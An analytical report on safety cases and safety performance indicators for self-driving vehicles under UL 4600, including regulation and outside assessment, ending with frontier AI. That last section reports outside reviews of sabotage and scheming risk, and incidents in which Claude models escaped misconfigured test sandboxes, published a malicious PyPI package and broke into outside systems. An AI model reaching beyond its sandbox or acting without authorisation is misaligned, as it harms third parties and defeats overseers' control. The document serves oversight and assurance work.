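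To find the assumptions, Leveson uses a hazard analysis called STPA. For every control action, such as an instruction from a person or a command from software, engineers ask when it could be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or too late. Engineers who applied these questions to Waymo's remote assistance would probably have written down the assumption that failed in Austin, that assistants recognise a school bus's signals. They could then have tested assistants on recorded scenes.

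UL 4600 links indicators to the claims that the developer chose to write, so an assessor can't use those links to find an assumption that was never written as a claim. A hazard analysis gives the assessor a separate list of assumptions to compare with the safety case. The assessor can also check whether the company decided in advance how to respond to a violation, which matters because people under pressure find reasons to dismiss bad news.

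The method depends on the imagination of the people who use it, and Leveson accepts that no process finds everything. Her best evidence about coverage comes from a drinking-water treatment plant, where researchers used an extension of STPA to look for warning signs. They found 43, and the plant was already using 6 of them. Managers and staff thought 14 of the 43 were important enough to add to the plant's safety management system. So the plant's own staff recognised gaps in its earlier indicators, but the trial did not test whether the new signs predict accidents.

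More indicators don't necessarily mean better coverage. Leveson notes that NASA was collecting 600 metrics a month on the Space Shuttle before the loss of Columbia, and that none helped to predict it. She also calls for a review after any serious accident that the indicators did not foreshadow. Her proposal is close to the first meta-SPI and predates it by nine years, but it goes further. She also wants the company to find out why it left out the indicator, since the same mistake may have led it to omit others.

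### What later work and field data add

Since 2024, researchers have mostly worked on choosing indicators more systematically. In *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025) look for reasons each claim might be false and use them to define indicators. The indicators therefore cover the weakest parts of the argument rather than those with the most easily collected data. They demonstrate the method on a construction-zone function and criticise existing approaches for not using field data.

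Wagner, Carlson and Dwyer (2025), in *The Sotif Meta-Algorithm*, combine STPA with calculated probabilities, so a company can use both Leveson's approach and a risk model. They also test statistically whether safety metrics match between simulation and reality. Unlike most of this work, theirs draws on commercial deployments of autonomous vehicles.

Experience on the road may also lead a company to change its thresholds. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) anticipates a number of violations early in commercial use, many of which will call for new assumptions or thresholds but leave the structure of the argument as it is. Changing a threshold is sensible if the first one was a guess, but it can also remove a warning. Leveson reports that operators at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had turned off the refrigeration unit and raised the temperature alarm's threshold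 to match before the 1984 gas release, one of the worst industrial accidents in history. An assessor should therefore ask for the history of each threshold, with the reason for every change.

There is little public evidence on how well indicators predict losses. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, which describes a European Union project on monitoring vehicles in service, calls such assessment "conceptual, not yet operational". Companies with large fleets are better placed to produce the evidence, because near misses and traffic violations are much more common than serious crashes. For each such event, a company could record whether an indicator lower in the same branch of the safety case had already shown a violation.

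Twenty such events would be enough for a first estimate. If a lower-level indicator had given warning before only eight of them, the company would know its coverage was poor. If warnings had come before all twenty, the true share of events without warning could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The company would have to restart the count after any update that changed the relevant software, and the estimate would apply only to the kinds of failure that had already occurred.

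## Company practice and the dispute over outside assessment

No company appears to have published a record of this kind. Self-driving companies publish safety reports, guidelines and accounts of their methods, but they usually write these themselves and rarely publish an outside assessor's findings with them.

### What companies have published

Uber doesn't build the self-driving vehicles on its app, so it has to decide which companies to admit. Uber (2025) describes the process in its safety guidelines for these partners. A partner submits a safety plan, meets Uber's safety team and demonstrates the service on site, and the team then recommends whether to admit the partner. The plan covers thresholds and procedures for reporting safety metrics. Once rides begin, the partner reports collisions, traffic citations, complaints and other indicators every month.

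Section 2.9 of the guidelines covers safety performance indicators. Uber suggests UL 4600 as one of four references and gives examples of what developers have shown the company, such as how they choose leading measures, set targets and collect data. It doesn't ask partners to tie each indicator to a safety case claim, and could hardly do so, since it encourages partners to write a safety case but doesn't require one. A partner could therefore satisfy section 2.9 with metrics that meet only the loose definition in UL 4600's first edition.

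Uber's reviewers work outside the developer, but they judge whether a submission is credible "without verifying assumptions and artifacts" that support it. If a partner has a safety case, they may compare some of its claims with industry practice. Uber applies no single standard or threshold to all its partners, and leaves each partner to decide whether its vehicle is safe enough for public roads. Uber isn't a neutral judge, because it expects self-driving vehicles to contribute more and more to its business, though it would also suffer if a partner's vehicle hurt a passenger.

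Outsiders can't learn from the guidelines how any particular partner performed. In January 2026, a month after Uber issued them, Bryant Walker Smith, who teaches law and engineering at the University of South Carolina, said of a robotaxi prototype that Uber was running with Nuro, "We don't know what safety standards, if any, Uber is adhering to." The quotation comes from Consumer Watchdog's *Uber License to Kill* (2026), a hostile report by an advocacy group, but the guidelines don't provide that information.

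Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, published a safety case framework in August 2026, when it began charging passengers in Las Vegas. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) describes the framework as the company's own methodology, not an independent certification. *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), CleanTechnica's reprint of Zoox's text, explains how the company estimates the rate of collisions, injuries and deaths, in miles per event. Zoox adds up the risks from the driving software, the vehicle and the operations, including mistakes by the remote staff who advise its robotaxis. Before any safety-relevant change, it updates the safety case and checks that the total risk meets its targets, which it bases on the record of human drivers on similar roads.

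Adding up the risk is a strength. UL 4600 highly recommends it but does not require it, and it would have exposed the lax limit in the invented audit. But a total can hide a claim that has become false. Suppose Zoox's target were one collision per 600,000 miles. The invented figures below show expected collisions per 10 million miles before and after a software update.

| Source of collisions | Before | After |
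|---|---|---|
| Driving software | 12 | 8 |
| Vehicle faults | 2 | 2 |
| Remote staff and other operations | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 16 | 15 |
| Miles per collision | 625,000 | 667,000 |

The fleet passes both times and looks a little safer after the update, although collisions caused by operations have more than doubled. If the safety case claimed that operations cause at most two collisions per 10 million miles, an indicator tied to that claim would reveal the change. Zoox tracks separate metrics for near misses, traffic rules and operations, which might also show it, but the reprinted text doesn't link these metrics to particular claims.

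Zoox's main figure is also partly a prediction. The company's software searches simulated traffic for the conditions most likely to cause a collision, and Zoox weights the results by how often its fleet meets those conditions. UL 4600 defines an indicator as a measured value, so the estimate needs to be checked against actual driving. Qi Hommes, the Zoox vice president in charge of system design, told Axios that the company regularly makes this comparison and that 3 million miles of driving have given it "quite a high confidence" in its predictions.

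That confidence may be justified for collisions. At the rate ULSE gives for conventional vehicles, human drivers would have about 12 crashes in 3 million miles, which is enough for a rough comparison. But 3 million miles is too few to justify confidence about deaths. The United States has roughly one road death per 80 million miles driven, so a fleet ten times as deadly would still have about a 69 per cent chance of driving 3 million miles without killing anyone.

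Zoox doesn't publish its target or its current estimate, as The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out. The company aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers but doesn't define "significantly". The reprinted text names ISO 26262 as a standard Zoox follows for the vehicle. It doesn't mention UL 4600 or an outside assessor.

Three weeks before the framework appeared, Zoox had recalled all 105 of its robotaxis after one drove into an active fire scene in Las Vegas. According to the recall report from NHTSA (2026), the software, which had been on public roads since 23 April, might not detect heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes. If Zoox followed its published procedure in April, the software passed the safety check despite this fault. Zoox accepts that a measure based on likelihood and severity can miss rare situations, and it keeps a separate set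 of simulated tests for them. An assessor using UL 4600 would have had a reason to ask about fire scenes, because the standard's scope text uses one as an example, but the answer might not have revealed the problem with smoke.

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has a section on safety performance indicators in its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), under the heading "Continuously Improve". Motional, a robotaxi developer, also uses the term in its *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment* (2026). Both documents are the companies' own accounts. They show that UL 4600's vocabulary has spread, but a company can use the term without tying its metrics to safety case claims.

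Waymo's long account of its reasoning, *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), defines the company's goal as the absence of unreasonable risk and breaks it down into smaller parts. Its criteria for dangerous driving behaviour take into account how severe a conflict could become and the vehicle's role in it. Waymo also reviews its own safety case, a process that *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (Waymo, 2023) calls a Case Credibility Assessment. This review resembles UL 4600's self-assessment more than an outside audit.

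An outside company has audited at least part of Waymo's work. *Waymo Safety Methodology*, a compilation posted online (kvynlim, 2026), lists an audit by TÜV SÜD, a German testing and inspection company, under a separate heading from Waymo's safety case. This is thin evidence because it doesn't establish that the auditors examined the indicators, and an audit of one programme, such as remote assistance, could reveal little about the rest.

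Waymo is more open about outcomes. It publishes data on its crashes and miles driven, and quotes David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, who hopes other companies will publish theirs too. Outsiders can use these data to check Waymo's crash record, but not how early its indicators would reveal a problem.

Mike Wagner, whose 2018 talk led to UL 4600, has gone furthest in describing how an outsider might assess the argument itself. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) offers a general safety case for autonomous vehicles. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) describes a method in which the assessor traces a developer's argument to a safety case that other experts have already reviewed, such as the 2024 framework, and then judges the quality of the evidence. Wagner has applied the method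 to several unnamed developers.

This helps reveal missing claims, which an audit of links can't find. If the reviewed case contains a claim about pedestrians hidden by parked vans and the developer's case doesn't, the assessor will notice the omission. But every developer may end up with the same blind spots as the shared template. Wagner and Carlan wrote their template at Edge Case Research, which sells safety services to the companies concerned, so someone else should test how much it leaves out.

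To check whether a company's indicators cover its main safety claims, an outsider would need a list of those claims that gives the indicator and threshold for each and marks any claim without an indicator. No company appears to have published such a list. Zoox comes closest to disclosing how it calculates risk, and Waymo comes closest to disclosing what happens on the road, but neither gives outsiders enough information to tell which failures would go unnoticed.

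### Inside and outside assessors

UL 4600 allows a developer's own employee to serve as the independent assessor. The best argument for this is speed. A company that updates its safety case before every release, as Zoox does, may need several assessments a month. An outside firm that took six weeks over each one would delay improvements, including fixes for dangerous faults, or would end up approving software the fleet no longer used.

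An employee also knows the system better than an outside assessor, who may spend most of a short assessment learning about it. That knowledge helps in judging whether a threshold is strict enough. Uber gives a similar reason for leaving safety decisions to its partners, which have operational details that Uber lacks.

Outside assessors have conflicts of interest too, since the developer usually chooses and pays them. A firm that refuses to sign may lose the client to one that is easier to satisfy. An employee who reports directly to the board, and whom the head of engineering can't dismiss, may be freer to object than a consultant hoping for next year's contract.

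But the employee still depends on the company's success. If a launch fails, colleagues may lose their jobs and everyone's shares may lose value. People who have worked together for years also tend to share assumptions, including wrong ones. An outside assessor who has reviewed five developers can ask why four of them count school-bus violations and the fifth doesn't. The approach behind the first draft of UL 4600 included external assessment for similar reasons, to capture lessons learned and make the process transparent.

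Wagner's method is one possible way to deal with the problem of speed. His assessors work alongside development and look for gaps early, so they don't have to begin again with each release. A company could also divide the work between an employee and an outsider, as companies already do with internal and external auditors of their accounts. The employee would check every release. The outsider would examine the whole safety case once a year, a random sample of releases in between, and the relevant part of the case after any serious incident.

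The Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group with a seat on the UL 4600 panel, wants regulators to ask about outside review. Its 2025 *Computer-Driven Vehicle (CDV) Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* contains 34 yes-or-no questions for officials and members of the public without engineering training. Question 2 is whether the company has a comprehensive safety case, with UL 4600 as an example. Question 3 is whether that case has passed an audit by "competent and qualified independent auditors".

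The checklist doesn't define "independent". A company whose own employee signed off on its safety case under UL 4600 could answer yes to question 3 in good faith, though the Center probably doesn't mean this. Adding "from outside the company" would remove the ambiguity.

The checklist also barely covers the safety case after launch. Two questions cover whether the vehicle stores enough data to explain a crash, and another asks the company to disclose significant risks that it hasn't reduced. None asks whether the company measures its claims on the road, or what it does when a claim turns out to be false. A company could answer yes to questions 2 and 3 based on a two-year-old audit, even if it had released a hundred software updates since then.

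Even an excellent outside audit does the public little good if nobody outside the company can read the result. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* found that a lack of public data made it unfeasible for San Francisco officials to assess robotaxis objectively. A confidential audit report would not help these officials, but they could at least question detailed findings published by an internal assessor.

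### Turning UL 4600 into a regulation

Koopman has long wanted regulators to use the industry's standards. *Debunking AV Industry Positions* (2021), a post on his Safe Autonomy blog, argues that a country must choose between old and new regulation, not between regulation and innovation. An old rule might specify the warning light for low tyre pressure, which is useless in a car without a driver, whereas a new rule would require that someone or something deal with the low pressure. Companies would find it hard to call such rules alien if the rules were based on conforming to standards the industry wrote, including UL 4600.

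UL 4600 would make an awkward regulation as it stands. American law requires federal vehicle safety standards to "be stated in objective terms", and courts enforce this strictly, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A conventional standard might give a speed, a road surface and a maximum stopping distance, so that two laboratories testing the same car should agree on whether it passes. UL 4600 instead calls for a safety case, and assessors who read the same one can disagree about whether it is compelling.

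On 27 May 2025, Koopman addressed this problem in his newsletter, *Autonomous System Safety*, by proposing to adapt UL 4600 into a regulatory standard. He wants the standard to be objective, meaning that its requirements do not depend on the assessor's opinion, and repeatable, meaning that they give the same result when someone else applies them.

To meet this goal, a regulator would need a rule for which reasons justify skipping a prompt element, and a basis for overruling a developer's choice of indicators and thresholds.

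A regulator could drop the parts that require judgement and check only that every indicator has a claim, a threshold and a software version, and that the company has recorded its response to each violation. Different inspectors would nearly always agree, but they would also pass the invented company's lax limit for late detections.

A better regulation would supply some of the missing figures. It could set a maximum risk for the whole vehicle and require the company to show, step by step, that its thresholds are consistent with that limit. It could also prescribe a few indicators for every fleet, such as violations per encounter with a stopped school bus or the share of remote-assistance requests that receive a wrong answer. Regulators could then compare companies, and no developer could leave those dangers unmeasured. Fixed indicators wouldn't cover unforeseen hazards, so each developer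 would still need others, which an assessor would have to judge.

The SELF DRIVE Act, which Congress has considered, would require safety cases for self-driving cars but would not solve the lack of outside assessment. Sidley expects the resulting federal standard to be unlike any other. Manufacturers would certify their own vehicles, according to The Trucker's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would allow autonomous manufacturers to self-certify*. At a congressional hearing, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that the bill did not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely to the government, Smart Cities Dive reported. A company could therefore write and approve its own safety case, then launch without anyone outside the company having read it.

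Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains that the bill also relies on self-certification. The bill covers commercial vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds, which leaves out most robotaxis. By June 2026, the House committee responsible for vehicle design had approved a broader vehicle bill without major self-driving provisions, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The truck bill would at least set a level of risk. It also requires a safety case, and ULSE promotes UL 4600 as a way for manufacturers to build one.

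### What governments ask for

The American proposal closest to outside assessment of a UL 4600 safety case came from the regulator, NHTSA, rather than Congress. In January 2025, its *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) set out a voluntary scheme called AV STEP. An applicant would submit an assessment of its safety case by an independent assessor with specialised expertise. The assessor would also review conformance to industry standards and, according to Covington's *NHTSA Proposes New Autonomous Vehicle Program* (2025), the company's safety management system. NHTSA would then decide whether to admit the applicant and on what terms.

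NHTSA's approach to metrics resembles UL 4600's. For some subjects, NHTSA would decide what a company must report on but let the company propose the metric or threshold. The company would have to explain why its choice was relevant to safety, and the independent assessment would inform the proposal. NHTSA could then compare companies' choices, which an assessor who sees only one company's figures cannot do. For example, if one company set its threshold for a type of traffic violation at ten times the level that others used, NHTSA could ask why.

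Applicants would also have to describe how they monitor whether their vehicles obey traffic laws, and NHTSA planned to publish much of what it received. In December 2025, after the school-bus incidents, NHTSA had to demand similar information from Waymo. A company in the programme would have provided this information before any such incidents, although providing it would not by itself have prevented them.

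The proposed programme was voluntary, and companies with the weakest safety cases would have the most reason to stay out. NHTSA stated that admission would be only a finding that the applicant had followed well-documented engineering processes and had the resources to deal with safety concerns, not an assurance of safety. It judged that the data, methods and metrics needed for a minimum standard of automated driving did not yet exist, and hoped the programme would help produce them.

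Both industry and labour had reservations. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), the carmakers' association, offered comments meant to encourage participation and limit unintended consequences for the industry. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, a federation of 37 transport unions, expressed safety concerns in *NHTSA’s Proposed Rule for AV Step Raises Serious Safety Concerns* (2025).

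The proposal then stalled. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reported in an interview with a former NHTSA chief counsel that the agency had not said whether it would finish the rule. Federal policy has since turned partly to removing old requirements. On 3 June 2026, NHTSA published 14 final rules that deleted obsolete text from its regulations, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

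NHTSA is also working on requirements for how self-driving vehicles behave, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The federal rulemaking agenda, which the White House budget office publishes, describes a plan to identify driving skills that NHTSA can assess with objective, repeatable tests, along with metrics to predict and track safety outcomes.

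Tests like these would fit American law much better than a safety case does, because a vehicle either stops for a simulated school bus or it doesn't. As with a driving test, though, a company could prepare for the known scenarios. A test would probably have missed Waymo's school-bus fault unless it included children, a bus and the right sequence of movements. The planned outcome metrics might make up for some of this if companies had to report them for each software release.

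NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) responds to NHTSA's updated framework on behalf of an association of city transport officials and recommends ways to make deployment in urban areas safe and accessible. These officials see problems that a developer's own metrics may leave out, such as a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine.

California decides whether companies may operate self-driving vehicles on its roads, so its regulator can ask them for a safety argument as well as data. A passage on heavy commercial vehicles in California DMV's *Proposed Regulatory Text* (2025) would require manufacturers to provide evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk and explain why the evidence supports that claim. The department could ask for more information if needed. It revised the text twice before completing the rules, according to its *Final Statement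 of Reasons*. Sierra Daily News reports that the results include stricter criteria for safety readiness, standards for remote staff and broader data reporting.

California comes close to requiring the reasoning in a safety case when it asks applicants why their evidence supports the claim. The department has no commercial interest in the answer and, unlike a UL 4600 assessor, can refuse a permit. Its staff would need the expertise to recognise a weak explanation and the time to examine every applicant's.

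The United Nations rules of June 2026 go further than American federal law by requiring audited safety governance and continuous monitoring. Their effect will depend on who carries out the audits and what the auditors check. In countries with type approval, such as those of the European Union, a public authority must approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it, so someone outside the company takes part in the decision. The United States has no such step for ordinary vehicles. Auditors of governance could check only that the company has a monitoring process, and not whether that process covers enough of its safety case.

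Britain has concentrated on how safe self-driving vehicles must be. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, aimed at making the vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Act also requires ministers to monitor and report on how the vehicles perform against the principles.

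The principles could provide the benchmark that UL 4600 lacks, but someone still has to turn "careful and competent" into numbers. A careful driver almost never passes a stopped school bus on purpose and might very occasionally fail to notice one. That could mean one violation in 10,000 encounters or one in a million, and the choice would determine whether many fleets passed.

### Testing whether outside assessors find more

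Both sides of this dispute argue mostly from incentives. They could measure how often each kind of assessor notices a weakness that later causes trouble. Assessors would record dated findings before each launch or major release. When a claim later failed on the road, researchers would check whether an assessor had questioned it.

Recall reports would be a convenient place to start. Without revealing how its software works, a company could add a few lines to each report on which claim in its safety case was false, whether the claim had an indicator, and who had last assessed it. For Zoox's smoke recall, these lines would show whether the assessors had overlooked the problem or had raised it and accepted the company's answer.

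Recalls alone would take a long time to show whether internal or external assessors more often question claims that later fail. Suppose internal assessors had questioned 30 per cent of the failed claims and external assessors 50 per cent. Researchers would need about 90 failed claims from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Zoox had four software recalls in roughly 13 months, according to The Next Web. If each recall involved one failed claim, a company with recalls at that rate would take about 24 years to produce 90. Researchers could gather enough cases much sooner by including near misses and traffic violations or by pooling records from several companies.

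The comparison could also mislead if companies chose their own assessors, because a developer with a strong safety case has less to fear from an outsider. Fleets with external assessors might then have fewer incidents even if the assessors made no difference. Researchers could avoid this by having internal and external assessors review the same safety cases without seeing each other's findings. They should also count the warnings that no failure followed, because an assessor who objected to every claim would never miss a failure.

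A company could run a faster experiment by planting 20 faults in a real safety case and giving copies to several internal and external teams to assess. Some faults would be missing links, such as an indicator without a threshold. Others would be lax limits, doubtful assumptions or deleted claims that were important. Besides comparing internal with external teams, the results would show how closely teams of the same kind agree, which is relevant to Koopman's aim of a repeatable standard.

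If both kinds of team found the missing links but only the outsiders found the deleted claims, regulators would have good grounds to require external review of coverage. If the insiders did better on lax limits because they knew the vehicle, it would make sense to leave routine threshold checks to them. If neither kind of team found many of the deleted claims, changing who signs the assessment would do little to improve coverage, and companies would do better to spend the money on hazard analysis and field data.

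## What the scheme offers for third-party review of deployed AI systems

Developers of general-purpose AI models face much the same problem as makers of self-driving cars. They argue before release that a model is safe enough, and then the model, its tools and the ways people use it keep changing. In December 2024 Carmen Cârlan, who had written the template safety case for autonomous vehicles with Wagner earlier that year, proposed a remedy with several colleagues in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI*. ("Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose ones.)

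The paper takes two ideas from the car industry: safety arguments that software can partly check, and UL 4600's safety performance indicators. A developer would use them to partly automate revisions to its safety case as new results came in. The paper's example is a template safety case about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

In a hypothetical case, a developer claims that its model can't give a skilled attacker much help because it solves only 12 per cent of a set of hacking exercises. The developer sets an indicator that counts 20 per cent as a violation. If someone then connects the model to better software tools and it solves 25 per cent, the claim is false, even though the model hasn't changed. The developer has to add safeguards, withdraw the tools or find a better argument.

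Later work has adopted the general idea more readily than the indicators. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) treats a safety case as something a developer keeps revising, because someone may find a new way around a model's safeguards or the other steps of an attack may become easier. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls for "continuous assurance cases", which would link each claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence is valid.

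Few safety cases include monitoring of those assumptions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) analysed 112 studies and found that at most 10 per cent link claims to monitoring in use and to what the organisation would do about the results. Developers' own policies can also be vague about monitoring. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 23 per cent for how it monitors its safeguards. That developer says it may update its safety cases if monitoring makes this necessary, but it does not specify what result would do so, which in UL 4600's terms is the threshold.

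Koopman's recent work on AI in physical systems supports feedback from the field but contains little about indicators. The slides *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (Koopman, 2025) define safety engineering as including hazard analysis, risk assessment, risk mitigation, validation and field feedback, but don't mention safety performance indicators. *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (James, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Koopman applied similar reasoning to medical devices and household robots, and complained of "a big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety". Safety arguments for general-purpose models also rely heavily on tests.

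### How outsiders review AI developers

METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several risk reports by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. In March 2026 METR reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in the later version generally clear, though more analysis would have helped in places.

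A third review was more critical. Anthropic had argued, partly based on a survey about how people used Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, for example, one answer changes the result by five percentage points. If Anthropic had fixed in advance how many "yes" answers would defeat its claim, readers could have seen at once whether the error mattered.

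METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, based on its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of reports resembles a lagging indicator, but it has no threshold and nobody is responsible for collecting the reports. METR also asked Anthropic for evidence that would be a more leading indicator of AI progress. METR's summary ties Anthropic's claim to a survey, but not to a quantity that someone will keep measuring.

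METR's own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also assesses the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It gives the exact month assessed and states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That statement lets readers judge how much the redactions matter. They can tell from the dates how old the findings are, but not which later measurement would overturn them.

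Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, which allowed outsiders to review it with little help from the company. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months on the review described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). DeepMind argues that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It claims that such harm would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of the model's own situation, and it concludes from its tests that the model lacks at least one of these.

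The reviewers could trace the claim to the test results, and they found a weak step on the way. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. A model with access to a similar update system might do comparable damage with no stealth at all. (Their other example, a $460 million trading loss at Knight Capital in 2012, is less convincing, because it falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers themselves set as the financial threshold for severe harm.)

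Barrett and colleagues found no measurement that would end DeepMind's safety case early. DeepMind applies the case to immediate successors of the model within four months, a limit that the reviewers call informal. DeepMind has alert thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and if a model stays below one, it assumes that later models will too until the next scheduled tests. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind will spend that time adding planning skills and awareness of context, which make a model more useful but also undermine the safety case. They want the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on the model's release or had published it only as research.

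*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an approach that would supply much of what is missing. Each audit finding would list its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer held. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as safety culture periodically, respond to new releases and serious incidents, and monitor fast-changing parts of the system automatically. They could also define their own metrics, so a developer couldn't avoid an awkward question by choosing a different indicator.

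The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two not yet feasible. The second level, their near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more access to confidential information and relies less on the companies' own statements. An auditor at that level could probably trace a monitored quantity to a claim if the company had written the claim down.

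The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, partly addresses this. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose large-scale risks. The report must justify accepting those risks and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. But a condition can be as vague as "if the model becomes much better at hacking". A reviewer can trace a measurement to the claim only if the developer specifies how much better, and on which test.

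*Frontier AI Auditing* and the other proposals would have developers disclose different things. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) would have them present the strongest counterarguments to their own safety conclusions and put full test methods in a technical annex. A list of safety performance indicators would fit well in such a report, since each violation of an indicator is a counterargument the developer has agreed in advance to take seriously.

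Outside reviewers also need access, which can make it harder for them to stay independent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the value of assessors without commercial or contractual ties to developers, but notes that they need the developers' permission to assess the models. Koopman's *Independence and Safety* defines an independent review as one by competent people with no substantive incentive to reach a particular result. The DeepMind reviewers had little contact with the company, but they also lacked a description of the system in use. METR has seen far more, on terms it negotiates with the developers.

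Outside review is also still optional in many cases. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not.

### An indicator for isolated test environments

Before releasing a model, developers often have it attempt hacking exercises inside what should be a closed network. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during such exercises and broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident. The same outside partner had built all the exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

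In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

If a safety case had claimed that test environments cannot reach outside systems, a suitable indicator would count outbound connections, with a threshold of zero. (This indicator is an illustration, not one that Anthropic reports using.) A single connection would falsify the claim, so the developer wouldn't need a statistical rule, as it would for a budget of one crash per 100 million kilometres.

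An assessor would first ask which environments the claim covers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions. Connections were expected in that test, so the claim should cover only environments meant to be isolated. The UK test needs a separate claim about what the model does with the access it has.

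The assessor could then make these requests.

| Request | Reason |
|---|---|
| A list of all isolated environments, including those that partners build | One partner had built the exercises in all four incidents |
| A list of permitted connections | The test may need a link to the computers that run the model, so "zero" has to mean zero others |
| Network logs showing the environment, model version and time | A transcript may not record every connection |
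| The time from the first connection to the end of the run | The runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours |
| The planned response to a violation | Other exercises from the same partner may have the same fault |

Anthropic's search for incidents shows why the network logs matter. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The scan missed other transcripts in which a model had access, which staff found in August while assembling transcripts for METR to examine. One of the missed transcripts contained an incident from January.

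Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged, about one in 52, and found the four known incidents and no others as severe. The search was thorough, but a log at the edge of the network could have raised an alarm during the January run. That run used an early version of Opus 4.6, so the runs with Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 almost certainly came later. Acting quickly on that alarm might have prevented them.

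The claim is also that environments *cannot* reach outside systems, but a count of zero shows only that none did. If a model solves its exercise without trying to connect, the count stays at zero even if the environment has unrestricted internet access. The assessor should therefore ask for a deliberate connection attempt from inside each environment before every run. If the attempt succeeds, the claim is false. If it fails but doesn't appear in the log, the log can't be trusted.

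This check matters even more if a long quiet period counts in the claim's favour. Herd and Heinemann turn a record of *r* successes and *s* failures into three numbers that add up to one:

- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Herd and Heinemann's 2,334 detected and 106 missed traffic cones give a belief of about 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. If each day without an outbound connection counted as a success, 200 such days would give a belief of 0.99. That belief would be the same even if the log covered only the developer's own network and the partner's environment had been open throughout. Herd and Heinemann add uncertainty by hand when they doubt their data, and an assessor could require the same until the deliberate connection attempts had shown that the log worked.

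Even with a reliable log, the assessor could not learn how a model behaves once it gets out. A developer would need a separate claim about that behavior, for example that the model stops when it finds evidence that a target is real. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal the problem because Anthropic had never tried an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope.

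Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent.

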